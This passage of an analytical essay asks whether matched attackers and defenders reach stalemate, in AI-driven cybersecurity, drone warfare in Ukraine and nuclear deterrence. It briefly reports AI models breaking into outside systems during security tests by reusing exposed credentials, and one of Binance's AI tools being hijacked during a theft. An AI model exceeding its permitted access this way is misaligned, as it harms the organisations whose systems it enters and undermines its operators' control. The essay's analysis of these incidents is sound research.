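| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 0.0193 |
| Defense: also keeping services fully running | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defense: also keeping every intruder out | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The defenders' lead disappeared when they had to keep services running, because agents often broke something while fixing something else. Chismon described the same problem, but here an outage only lost the agents points. Under the strictest definition of success, attackers succeeded nearly twice as often as defenders. With so few matches, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor to about 30 in the attackers'. The experiment was too small to show whether the two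 roles are equally hard.

The draws are also weaker evidence for stalemate than they seem. Thirteen teams got into the opposing machine, but only six captured a flag, and one of those then took full control. The researchers calculate that if every team that got in had captured a flag, 15 of the 23 matches would have had a winner instead of 11. With an hour instead of 15 minutes, more of these teams might have captured one.

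Team 2 won nine of the 11 decided matches, although the two teams used identical agents and Team 1 spent about a third more on computing. If each decided match were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 percent of the time. The result may have been luck. It may also reflect a difference in setup, since the researchers did not swap the teams' positions.

Two of the seven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and they conclude by urging defenders to adopt such tools. Human operators sometimes had to redirect agents that were stuck. The platform that hosted the matches closed in June 2025, so nobody can extend the series under the same conditions.

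Newer head-to-head trials are hard to find. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), by one of the same researchers, reports a test on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. An AI defender contained attacks that fully compromised the same robots without it. The test shows that an AI defender is much better than none, but it can't show how often equally strong attackers and defenders fight to a draw. Mayoral-Vilches also cites the earlier experiment as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers", which is true of only the first of that experiment's three comparisons.

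### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix their own flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

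The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview against two simulated networks. On one of them, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving quickly.

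In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. It puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

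Epoch AI found less clear evidence that models had improved at finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the newest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The clearest gains were in sorting serious flaws from trivial ones and raising fewer false alarms, which both help defenders decide what to fix first.

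With Glasswing, Anthropic deliberately avoided an even match by giving defenders the stronger tool before attackers had anything comparable. What happened in the following months is evidence about defenders with a head start, and may not hold when both sides have models of this strength.

### Record patching, and a smaller rise in attacks

Defenders used the head start to fix more flaws. Before June, Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month. It fixed 975 in September, 1,415 in October and 1,093 in November. Its total for the year is more than 5,100, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. Across all software, publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). In September, experts had expected about 96,000 for the whole year.

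On 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patching. A month later, attackers had exploited only three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). When Microsoft released its November fixes, it knew of one flaw that attackers were already using. In July, the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1 percent of flaws discovered by AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

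Estimates of how much attacks have grown differ by source. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. Researchers at Cisco's security group Talos found that this list grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while disclosures grew 105 percent. Rosendahl (2026) points out in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that the list had already grown by 30 percent the year before, so growth in 2026 has been only slightly above the earlier rate.

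Google's figures are less reassuring. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's summary in *Google* (2026) of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from fewer than 11 to about 18. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's estimate of the growth as almost 100 percent, presumably because Google compares the same months of each year.

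| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Microsoft fixed per month | About 100 before June | 975 to 1,415 from September to November |
| Flaws disclosed per month, all software | 5,045 in January | 10,740 in August |
| Exploited flaws per month, Google's count | 10.6 on average in 2025 | 17.6 on average from January to August |

The share of known flaws that attackers exploit has fallen because the number of known flaws has grown so quickly. The number they exploit has still risen, and that number, rather than the share, determines how often a company with a flawed server is attacked.

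A flaw that a defender finds can also become more dangerous for a while, because publishing the fix shows attackers where to look. Early in 2026, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of its disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more groups were using it. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to look for unknown flaws. They attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to known, high-risk flaws.

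The time defenders have to install a fix was shrinking well before Mythos. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. A median of zero means that at least half of the 2025 flaws had an exploit by the day they were disclosed. A hospital that takes 471 days to deploy a fix would have been ahead of the median exploit in 2018, but not in 2023 or 2025. The sample leaves out the great majority of flaws, which are never exploited.

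Old flaws remain useful to attackers too. Rosendahl found that a third of the exploited flaws on CISA's list for this year dated from 2025 or earlier. A fix was probably available for most of them, but many victims had not installed it, so finding flaws ten times faster would not have helped them.

AI models have also broken into real systems by accident. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An agent needs no special hacking skill to break into an organization that leaves such details exposed.

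### The Binance theft

In late October, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026), the theft is regarded as the largest of its kind, and the FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor. The FBI also blames the group for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so the record more than quadrupled in under two years.

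The losses were partly reversible. The US Secret Service says it identified and froze stolen funds within minutes. By 23 November, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That leaves up to about $3.4 billion out of reach.

It isn't clear how much AI helped the thieves. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that only the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools was new, and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the theft is poor evidence about what happens when both sides have strong agents. It does show that an agent with broad access to a company's systems is one more thing for attackers to take over.

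The patching figures count flaws in software, so they would hardly reflect Binance's loss. A theft that depends on deceiving employees may not involve any flaw that a software maker could fix. Attackers can therefore do very well even in a year when few flaws are exploited.

### Do different AI systems find the same flaws?

In the software model, matched defenders do much better if both sides find the same flaws. For human searchers, the RAND Corporation's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that others would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the rate at 15 to 20 percent in *Taking Stock* (2017), based on flaws in common software such as browsers and phones. Even at the higher rate, an attacker could expect to keep most of its secret flaws for a year.

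There are only scattered hints about AI systems. Epoch AI's review cites a report by the startup AISLE that even some small, openly available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognizing an already publicized flaw is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result overstates how often small models would find the same flaws unaided.

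The other hint comes from curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data. Its maintainers had searched it for flaws with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model reported five flaws, but only one was real, and that one was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than the earlier tools.

Curl may be close to defensive saturation, with almost no flaws left to find, which would be excellent news for anyone who can search as thoroughly. Or the models may share blind spots, and a different kind of searcher could still find flaws they all miss. The curl result is consistent with both explanations.

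Researchers could estimate how many flaws a piece of code contains by having two models search it independently and counting the flaws that both find. If each model finds 50 flaws and every flaw is equally easy to find, the expected number in common is 50 × 50 divided by the total number of flaws. Ten in common would then imply about 250 flaws in total, and 40 in common would imply only about 63. If both models favor the same easy flaws, this estimate is too low, so researchers would also have to plant some hard flaws and see which models find them. A public test of this kind on the leading models would do more to settle the matter than another count of patches.

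### Stalemate, steady losses or a lag?

No state has defeated another by hacking alone, so in one sense the record between states looks like a stalemate. The better explanation for this is that hacking rarely does enough damage to decide a conflict, and that states can absorb the damage and repair it. Equal skill explains it less well, because unevenly matched states show the same pattern. If AI made severe and lasting attacks much easier, the first explanation would be weaker, even if both sides had the AI.

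For companies, "steady losses" is a better description. Attackers breach some company every week, most victims recover, and the attackers profit enough to continue. The losses are very uneven: a typical month includes many small thefts, and then a single theft costs $6 billion. This resembles the model by Cosandal and colleagues, in which a few long-lived flaws cause most of the damage. An average taken over a quiet period can therefore badly understate the risk.

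Attacks could still catch up later, though there is some reason to doubt it. CISA's list is only about 5 percent longer than it would be if it had grown by 30 percent again this year, as it did the year before. That is a small effect for a year in which AI greatly changed the search for flaws. Dontje also expects the flood of disclosures to subside once software makers have worked through the backlog of old code and begun checking new code with AI before release.

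However, attackers have not had long to catch up. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in April, so other developers would be expected to reach its level around November. Epoch AI's range for the lead puts that date between July 2026 and May 2027. Criminals may need some months more to get such models and learn to use them. If attackers are only lagging, the count of exploited flaws should rise during 2027. If the count instead stays flat through the end of that year, and attackers' tools are by then as good as the defenders', that would be the strongest evidence so far that matched AI favors the defense.

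## Battles of attrition between matched forces

An army can't restore the soldiers it loses the way a company can restore its servers after a break-in, so small differences in a battle can add up. Two simple models differ on how much this matters. In Lanchester's square law, a 10 percent advantage in numbers is enough to destroy the enemy. In the war of attrition, two equal sides keep fighting until their combined losses equal, on average, the value of the prize.

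### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. Suppose every soldier can aim at any enemy soldier and picks a new target as soon as the old one falls. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other army. If the armies have *A* and *B* soldiers, and each soldier hits *k* enemies a day, then

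*A* shrinks by *kB* a day, and *B* shrinks by *kA* a day.

Over a short time *A*² falls by 2*A* × *kB* and *B*² falls by 2*B* × *kA*. These amounts are equal, so *A*² − *B*² never changes, a result called the *square law*. If 1,100 soldiers meet 1,000, the difference between the squares is 210,000, and when the smaller army reaches zero the larger one still has √210,000, or about 458.

The *linear law* describes fighting in which soldiers cannot gang up on an opponent, such as a series of one-on-one duels. Both sides lose the same number, so if 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 until one side is wiped out, 100 survive. The same law holds if both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger army has more guns but also offers more targets.

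The larger army therefore wins under either law, but it loses 642 soldiers under the square law and 1,000 under the linear one. Skill also compensates less for smaller numbers when armies can concentrate their fire. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers twice as effective to match it under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law.

Concentration can also reverse the result. Suppose the 1,100 arrive in two successive groups of 550. Under the square law, the 1,000 beat the first group with 835 left and the second with 628 left, because they never face all 1,100 at once.

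Under either law, a battle ends undecided only if somebody stops fighting. If two armies of exactly 1,000 fight to the end under the square law and hits occur at random, each army is equally likely to win, and the winner has about 190 survivors on average.

### A level contest that tips over

Real armies get replacements. Suppose each army receives 10 new units a day, and each unit destroys a hundredth of an enemy unit a day. If both armies have 1,000 units, their daily losses equal their replacements, and the contest can go on indefinitely. The table shows what happens if one army starts with 1,005 units and the other with 995.

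| Day | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,005 against 995 | 1,005 against 995 |
| 200 | 1,037 against 963 | 1,005 against 995 |
| 400 | 1,273 against 727 | 1,005 against 995 |
| 500 | 1,742 against 258 | 1,005 against 995 |

Under the square law, the larger army loses a little less each day than the smaller one, so the gap grows by 1 percent a day. An observer would probably call this a stalemate for more than six months, but the smaller army is gone by day 530. Under the linear law, both sides lose the same number every day, so the gap stays at ten units. A deadlock between nearly equal forces is therefore stable only if the stronger side cannot concentrate its fire.

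### The war of attrition

Lanchester's equations don't model when a side would rather give up. The biologist John Maynard Smith modeled this, originally for animals competing over food or territory. For example, two sides might contest a prize worth 100. Each loses 1 for every day it stays, and whichever quits first leaves the prize to the other.

Quitting on a fixed day can't be part of an equilibrium between equals, because a rival who knew the day would wait one day longer. Each side must therefore choose its quitting day at random, and it will do so only if staying and leaving are equally good for it. Suppose a side loses 1 point for each day it stays and wins 100 points if its rival quits that day. Staying and leaving are then equally good when the rival has a 1 percent chance of quitting each day. If both sides quit at that rate, the chance that at least one quits is about 2 percent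 per day, and the contest lasts about 50 days on average.

Each side then pays 50 on average and has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is zero. Together, the two sides spend as much on average as the prize is worth. About one contest in seven lasts more than 100 days, by which time each side has spent more than the value of the prize. Continuing is still not a mistake then, because the money already spent is gone either way and the prospects are the same as on the first day.

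This is a deadlock rather than a draw, and it ends only when one side gives in and the other wins.

Lowering the daily cost of fighting doesn't help either side. If AI halves that cost, each side will fight another day for half the chance that the other quits, so the average contest lasts 100 days instead of 50 and still costs each side 50. Replacing soldiers with machines may therefore not make wars of attrition less wasteful, at least where the cost that falls is the one that matters to leaders.

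The same game has other equilibria, in which one side quits at once because it is sure that the other never will. Two equally able sides can therefore have an immediate winner, depending only on what each believes. The randomized equilibrium also gives an odd result when the sides differ. If Ann loses 2 for each day she stays and Bob loses 1, Bob has to quit at twice Ann's rate to keep her indifferent between staying and quitting, so the side that finds the contest harder wins two times in three. It seems more plausible that Ann would give up early, in which case a modest difference in endurance could decide the contest before much fighting.

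### Biddle's argument about skill

Both models treat an army as a number. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has or how advanced its weapons are. Since about 1918, in his account, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy any large group that moves in the open. Armies survive it through a set of methods he calls the modern system.

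An attacker using these methods moves in small groups from cover to cover while other units fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. A defender spreads out, hides and prepares positions in depth, with reserves behind them, so attackers who get through the front line meet a second line and then a counterattack. These methods take long training and a lot of trust in junior officers, and many armies never learn them. Biddle argues that new weapons mostly widen the gap between armies that have mastered the methods and armies that haven't.

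Two of his cases contrast an attack that gained a lot of ground with one that stalled. In March 1918, Germany's Operation Michael advanced about 40 miles on a front that had barely moved in three years. The Germans attacked in the new way, and the British had not finished preparing their defenses in depth. In July 1944, Britain had more of nearly everything, and its Operation Goodwood sent hundreds of tanks forward after a huge air bombardment. But Germany had prepared better, and the tanks drove in dense formations into its deep defense and stalled after about seven miles.

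Biddle's argument supports the case for stalemate when both armies are skilled, since breakthroughs happen mainly when one side gets the methods wrong. AI might make such mismatches rarer, because an army needs years to train good infantry but can copy a good drone-flying program to every drone overnight. However, Biddle's methods depend on hiding, which is getting harder as sensors improve.

### The front in Ukraine

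Russia's war in Ukraine is the best available test, though the two sides are not identical. Russia has far more people to draw on, while Ukraine has Western help and a lead in some kinds of drone. Neither army planned for a war like this one. Ukraine had no real drone industry in 2022 but expects to make 10 million drones this year, compared with more than 7 million for Russia, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026).

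Two studies from CSIS, a Washington research center, measure how far the front has moved in particular offensives. *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* has figures for 2025, and *Russian Blood and Treasure* has figures up to June 2026.

| Offensive | Period | Distance | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's opening invasion | Early 2022 | | About 3,000 to over 7,000 m |
| Russia toward Chasiv Yar | February 2024 to January 2026 | 10 km | 15 m |
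| Russia toward Pokrovsk | February 2024 to January 2026 | 50 km | 70 m |
| Russia toward Huliaipole | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18.5 km | 297 m |
| Russia toward Kostiantynivka | August 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 m |
| Russia toward Sloviansk | December 2025 to June 2026 | 15 km | 90 m |
| Ukraine near Oleksandrivka | January to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 m |

Most of these offensives moved about as fast as the Battle of the Somme in 1916, or slower. Ukraine's counterattack was no faster than Russia's attacks, so poor Russian training can't be the whole explanation. Russia took 4,831 square kilometers of Ukraine in 2025, and at that rate it would need about a century to take the rest.

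In 2026 even that progress stopped. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 3, 2025* (2025) gives an average Russian gain of 176 square miles (about 456 square kilometers) a month for 2025, using data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's offensive stalls as troops lose 116 square kilometers in a month* (2026) reports that ISW counted a net Russian loss of 116 square kilometers in April 2026. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) puts ISW's count for October at a net loss of 27 square kilometers, an average retreat of about 27 meters along a front of more than 1,000 kilometers.

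Observers disagree about which way the front line moved in November. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, report ISW's estimate of a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports a net Russian loss.

### Why neither side can mass its forces

The pace is slow mainly because of the *kill zone*, a belt along the front where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. CSIS puts its width at about 20 to 40 kilometers, and NPR gives a similar estimate of roughly 10 to 20 miles. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that one group of soldiers needed four hours to walk one kilometer because they had to hide every time they heard a drone. Moving at night is worse because thermal cameras pick out body heat.

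Drones cause most of the casualties, though probably a smaller share than the highest estimates suggest. CSIS cites estimates that they cause more than 90 percent of Russian casualties. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that they account for 95 percent of strikes, but a strike may not cause any casualties. The Ukrainian defense ministry says drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October, as Rushton (2026) reports in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. The monthly toll peaked at almost 34,000 in March. Ukraine's General Staff counted more than 40,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded in each month from July to September, so if both counts use the same definitions, drones caused at most 85 percent of the losses in those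 months. Both counts come from Ukraine, one of the warring sides.

Sensing stops attacks by revealing the concentration of units that an attack needs. Suppose two armies have 1,000 units each, with 100 in each of ten sectors, and one secretly gathers 300 in a single sector. Under the square law, those 300 beat the 100 defenders and lose only 17.

Now suppose the defender can see the build-up, which takes five days. Drones destroy a tenth of the gathering force each day, reducing it to 177 units. Meanwhile, the defender brings in 100 units from neighboring sectors, so the attacker's 177 meet 200 and lose. Better sensors take away the local superiority that lets an attacker win, even though the two armies are the same size throughout. Rob Lee, who follows the war for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told NPR that neither side can now assemble a large ground force without the other detecting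 it.

If both sides see equally well, the side that moves less benefits more, because a soldier in a covered hole is harder to find than one who is walking. Lee says Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile in many places, mostly underground. They act as spotters for drone crews farther back. Lines this thin would once have risked a breakthrough, because a defender needs a certain density to cover a front. Ukraine makes enough drones to send about 39 per mile of front per day, so drones may now supply most of that density.

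Russia has responded by sending groups of up to half a dozen soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions. This avoids the heavy losses of a massed assault but captures only small pockets of ground. Biddle's advice to disperse still holds, but attackers must now spread out so much that they have too few soldiers in one place to break through.

### A front can stand still while one side runs out

The war in Ukraine may be less of a stalemate than it looks on a map. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded in November, while Russia signs up roughly 29,000 recruits a month, according to Smart and Pfarrer. Some of the wounded will return, and Ukraine has reason to overcount. But CSIS also found that Russia probably lost more soldiers than it recruited in the first half of the year, using its own lower estimate of 30,000 to 34,000 losses a month against 27,000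 recruits. It estimates that the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties rose to nearly 8:1, from between 2:1 and 3:1 for most of the war.

Neither army can keep losing more soldiers than it replaces, so limited reserves put a deadline on a war of attrition, which Maynard Smith's model leaves out. Russia's government could postpone that deadline by drafting people, as it did in 2022. The outcome may therefore depend more on how much each society will bear than on the fighting in the kill zone. CSIS calculates that since the Second World War, 21 percent of wars between states have ended in a battlefield victory, 30 percent in a ceasefire and 16 percent in a peace agreement. These figures include wars between unevenly matched states.

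### What could restore movement

Surprise attacks can still gain ground where the other side isn't watching. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed a lightly guarded border into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week their commander claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometers. By December 2025, Ukraine held only 4 square miles (about 10 square kilometers) in the Kursk and Belgorod regions combined, according to Russia Matters.

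An army can also attack the enemy's sensors. Russia's Rubikon unit hunts Ukrainian drone crews and cuts their supply lines. An attacker that destroyed most of the crews in one sector could gather a force there. Outsiders can blind an army too. Early in 2026, SpaceX limited Russia's access to Starlink satellite internet, which CSIS thinks helped Ukraine's counterattacks. Ukraine could still plan and win larger operations in the autumn, such as Operation Vivaldi near Lyman, which stopped Russia from surrounding a belt of fortified cities (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*).

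The effect of faster adaptation depends on whether both sides speed up. Suppose one army finds a new method that works for six weeks before the enemy counters it. At 3,000 meters a day, the slow end of the 2022 invasion, it could advance 126 kilometers in that time. If AI helped the enemy find a counter in one week, it would advance only 21 kilometers. Better software doesn't make trucks and soldiers move faster, so when both sides adapt faster, each new method gains less ground. If only the attacker speeds up, it can have the next method ready before the enemy has countered the last one.

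Autonomous swarms are the most serious challenge to the deadlock, because they can strike one place together without gathering first. Ukraine's Hornet drone costs about $6,000 and flies up to 150 kilometers. Its onboard AI recognizes targets and steers the last part of its flight, so jamming its satellite signal doesn't stop it. Hundreds of such drones could take off from hundreds of places and arrive over one village in the same minute. Defenders wouldn't see them massed until it was too late to thin them out. A Ukrainian air force spokesman compared facing a mass attack to being a goalkeeper with ten balls flying at once.

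The defender's drones can converge just as quickly, though, and after a swarm clears a village, someone still has to occupy it. Ground robots already carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded, and some carry machine guns. An army that could occupy ground with robots would lose fewer soldiers in the kill zone, but the robots would still have to survive there.

Industrial output may matter more than any of this. If armies with 10 million and 7 million drones fought until the smaller supply ran out, the larger side would have about 7 million left under the square law and 3 million under the linear law. Drones don't fight one another this neatly, but the comparison shows how much a production lead could help a side that can use all its drones at once.

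### Could general AI win by genius or speed?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Weisiger (2025) asks whether a state that alone had artificial general intelligence (AGI) could win wars with better or faster decisions. This is the strongest version of the case for movement, and he doubts it. His reasons should apply even more to evenly matched sides, since he gives one side a large advantage in ability.

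Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist will sometimes guess wrong, because a competent enemy varies its choices unpredictably, as the best players of Colonel Blotto do. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allied generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking force. An AGI might have found the German plan, but it would still have been a gamble. Against dispersed and hidden troops who give up ground to gain time, he writes, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." The best route through would only be the one with the fewest losses.

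He thinks superior intelligence would help most with hacking, but argues that an AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from the internet. This barrier is weaker than it sounds, since Stuxnet got into Iran's uranium plant, which was also cut off.

Speed would let an AGI coordinate swarms and watch a whole battlefield at once, and Weisiger accepts that this might remove what now makes attacks so hard. But he argues that every successful weapon becomes the enemy's main target. In Ukraine, armies responded to drones with jamming and nets over the roads. Firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long, so even a brilliantly commanded army can fight only as fast as it can replace its machines. Nuclear weapons would also keep an AGI's owner from threatening another nuclear power's survival. And winning a battle doesn't guarantee the political result, as the United States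 learned in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take, because moving near them would become ever more dangerous. He concludes that the first state to get AGI would have a smaller advantage than many people assume.

The argument is weakest on supply, because it treats the rate at which an army replaces its machines as a limit on what AGI can achieve, when AGI could also design and run the factories. Under the square law, an attacker that doubled its output of drones while the defender's stayed the same would be four times as strong. Two rivals with the same AI might both double their output and stay level, but only if they had similar access to metals, chips, electricity and factory space, which equal skill at fighting does not guarantee.

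## Deterrence between equals

Attacks in Ukraine stall because drones kill the attackers on the way. Two nuclear powers can also reach a standstill, even though either could destroy the other's cities within an hour. Neither tries because the victim would do the same in return.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of this kind of stalemate in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes Schelling's view that deterrence needs both a threat to hurt the other side if it attacks and an assurance not to if it doesn't. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. In deterrence by denial, the other side doesn't attack because it expects the attack to fail.

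Better defenses strengthen deterrence by denial, but they can undermine deterrence by punishment. A state that could stop every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore restricted missile defenses in a 1972 treaty, deliberately keeping both sides vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites that treaty as a model for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

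Deterrence by punishment does not fit the fourth premise of the stalemate argument well. A state whose wall holds can keep the outcome undecided whatever its rival does. But a threat works only if the rival believes it and cares enough about its own losses, and a state cannot control what its rival believes, however skilled it is.

### What a threat needs

To deter a rival, a state needs weapons that would survive an attack, which strategists call second-strike capability. The rival has to believe that the state would use them and know which actions would lead it to do so. The state also has to know who attacked it.

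Deterrence requires an attacker to believe that its victim would retaliate, but retaliation gains a destroyed country nothing. A perfectly calculating victim might therefore not retaliate, and an attacker might count on that. One remedy is to automate the decision. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which most accounts say could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and headquarters didn't answer. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that very few scholars favor automating nuclear use. Those who do argue that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave leaders too little time to respond, so automatic retaliation would deter better.

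Lonergan points out that an autonomous machine that is certain to strike back makes a threat more believable, but a rival also needs assurance that the machine will hold fire if nobody attacks. The rival won't have that assurance if it doubts that anyone could call the machine off.

Missile attacks are easy to trace because satellites detect the launch. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry about cyberattacks, slow-acting biological weapons, and AI-made disinformation that hides the culprit. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. If the victim has less than a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker gains on average. Retaliating against the wrong state weakens deterrence further, because states can then no longer stay safe by holding back.

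Even a threat that meets all these conditions deters only when the stakes are worth the risk. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine didn't matter enough to Americans to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state with far better AI could win proxy wars even while its rival's nuclear arsenal stayed intact.

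When two states with equal arsenals confront each other directly, one of them can also win. Suppose they both want an island, each would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and an accidental war becomes more likely the longer the confrontation lasts. A state that values the island at *V* does better by standing firm to win it than by giving it up only while the risk of war is below *V*/(*V* + 100). A state that values the island at 5 will accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent, and one that values it at 2 will accept only 2 percent. When the risk reaches 3 percent, the second state backs down. Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking, and its outcome depends on how much risk each state will accept rather than on skill or firepower.

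### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a state has 100 weapons, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*^100.

This determines how tempting an attack is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition that follows the political scientist Robert Powell's work on nuclear crises. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys everything, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. An attack breaks even when the prize is worth

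(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*.

The table's last column leaves out *I* and gives the break-even prize as a multiple of the damage from retaliation.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives | Prize needed, as a multiple of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 99.997% | About 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.11 |
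| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.01 |

An attacker that can destroy 90 percent of its rival's weapons still can't sensibly attack, because the rival can retaliate with the rest. Almost all the improvement in the attacker's prospects comes in the last few percent, so a deterrent can look safe through years of improvement in tracking and then fail quickly. This assumes that one surviving weapon does as much harm as 100 would. Leaders may fear one warhead less than 100, though few gains are likely to be worth losing a city.

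A larger arsenal helps because the chance that at least one weapon survives an attack depends roughly on the average number of survivors. An arsenal of 1,000 weapons, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being destroyed, is therefore about as safe as 100 weapons, each with a 99 percent chance. Missile defense helps the attacker. If it shoots down nine in ten of the weapons that survive from the arsenal of 100, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent.

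These results assume that the weapons fail independently, but real weapons share weaknesses. Suppose the attacker has a 10 percent chance of jamming the system that carries launch orders. In the table's first row, the chance of retaliation falls from 99.997 to 90 percent, and the prize needed to justify an attack falls from 38,000 times the damage to nine times. Building another 1,000 weapons wouldn't help, because they would all depend on the same system.

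Detection can fail or succeed all at once too. Imagine a new sensor with a 99 percent chance of revealing every submarine and a 1 percent chance of revealing none. Each submarine is in as much danger as in the table's second row, but the chance that any survives is now 1 percent instead of 63. (If the sensor doesn't work, though, the whole fleet survives to retaliate.)

Variety protects against shared weaknesses. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of defeating each of three kinds of weapon, its chance of defeating all three is one in 1,000. The United States spreads its warheads over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. But as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, which Goldstein and Salib describe as a single point of failure. Generous and colleagues think the country should prepare more kinds of retaliation that don't share the existing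 weaknesses, although they concede that this could start an arms race.

### Better AI for the hunter and the hunted

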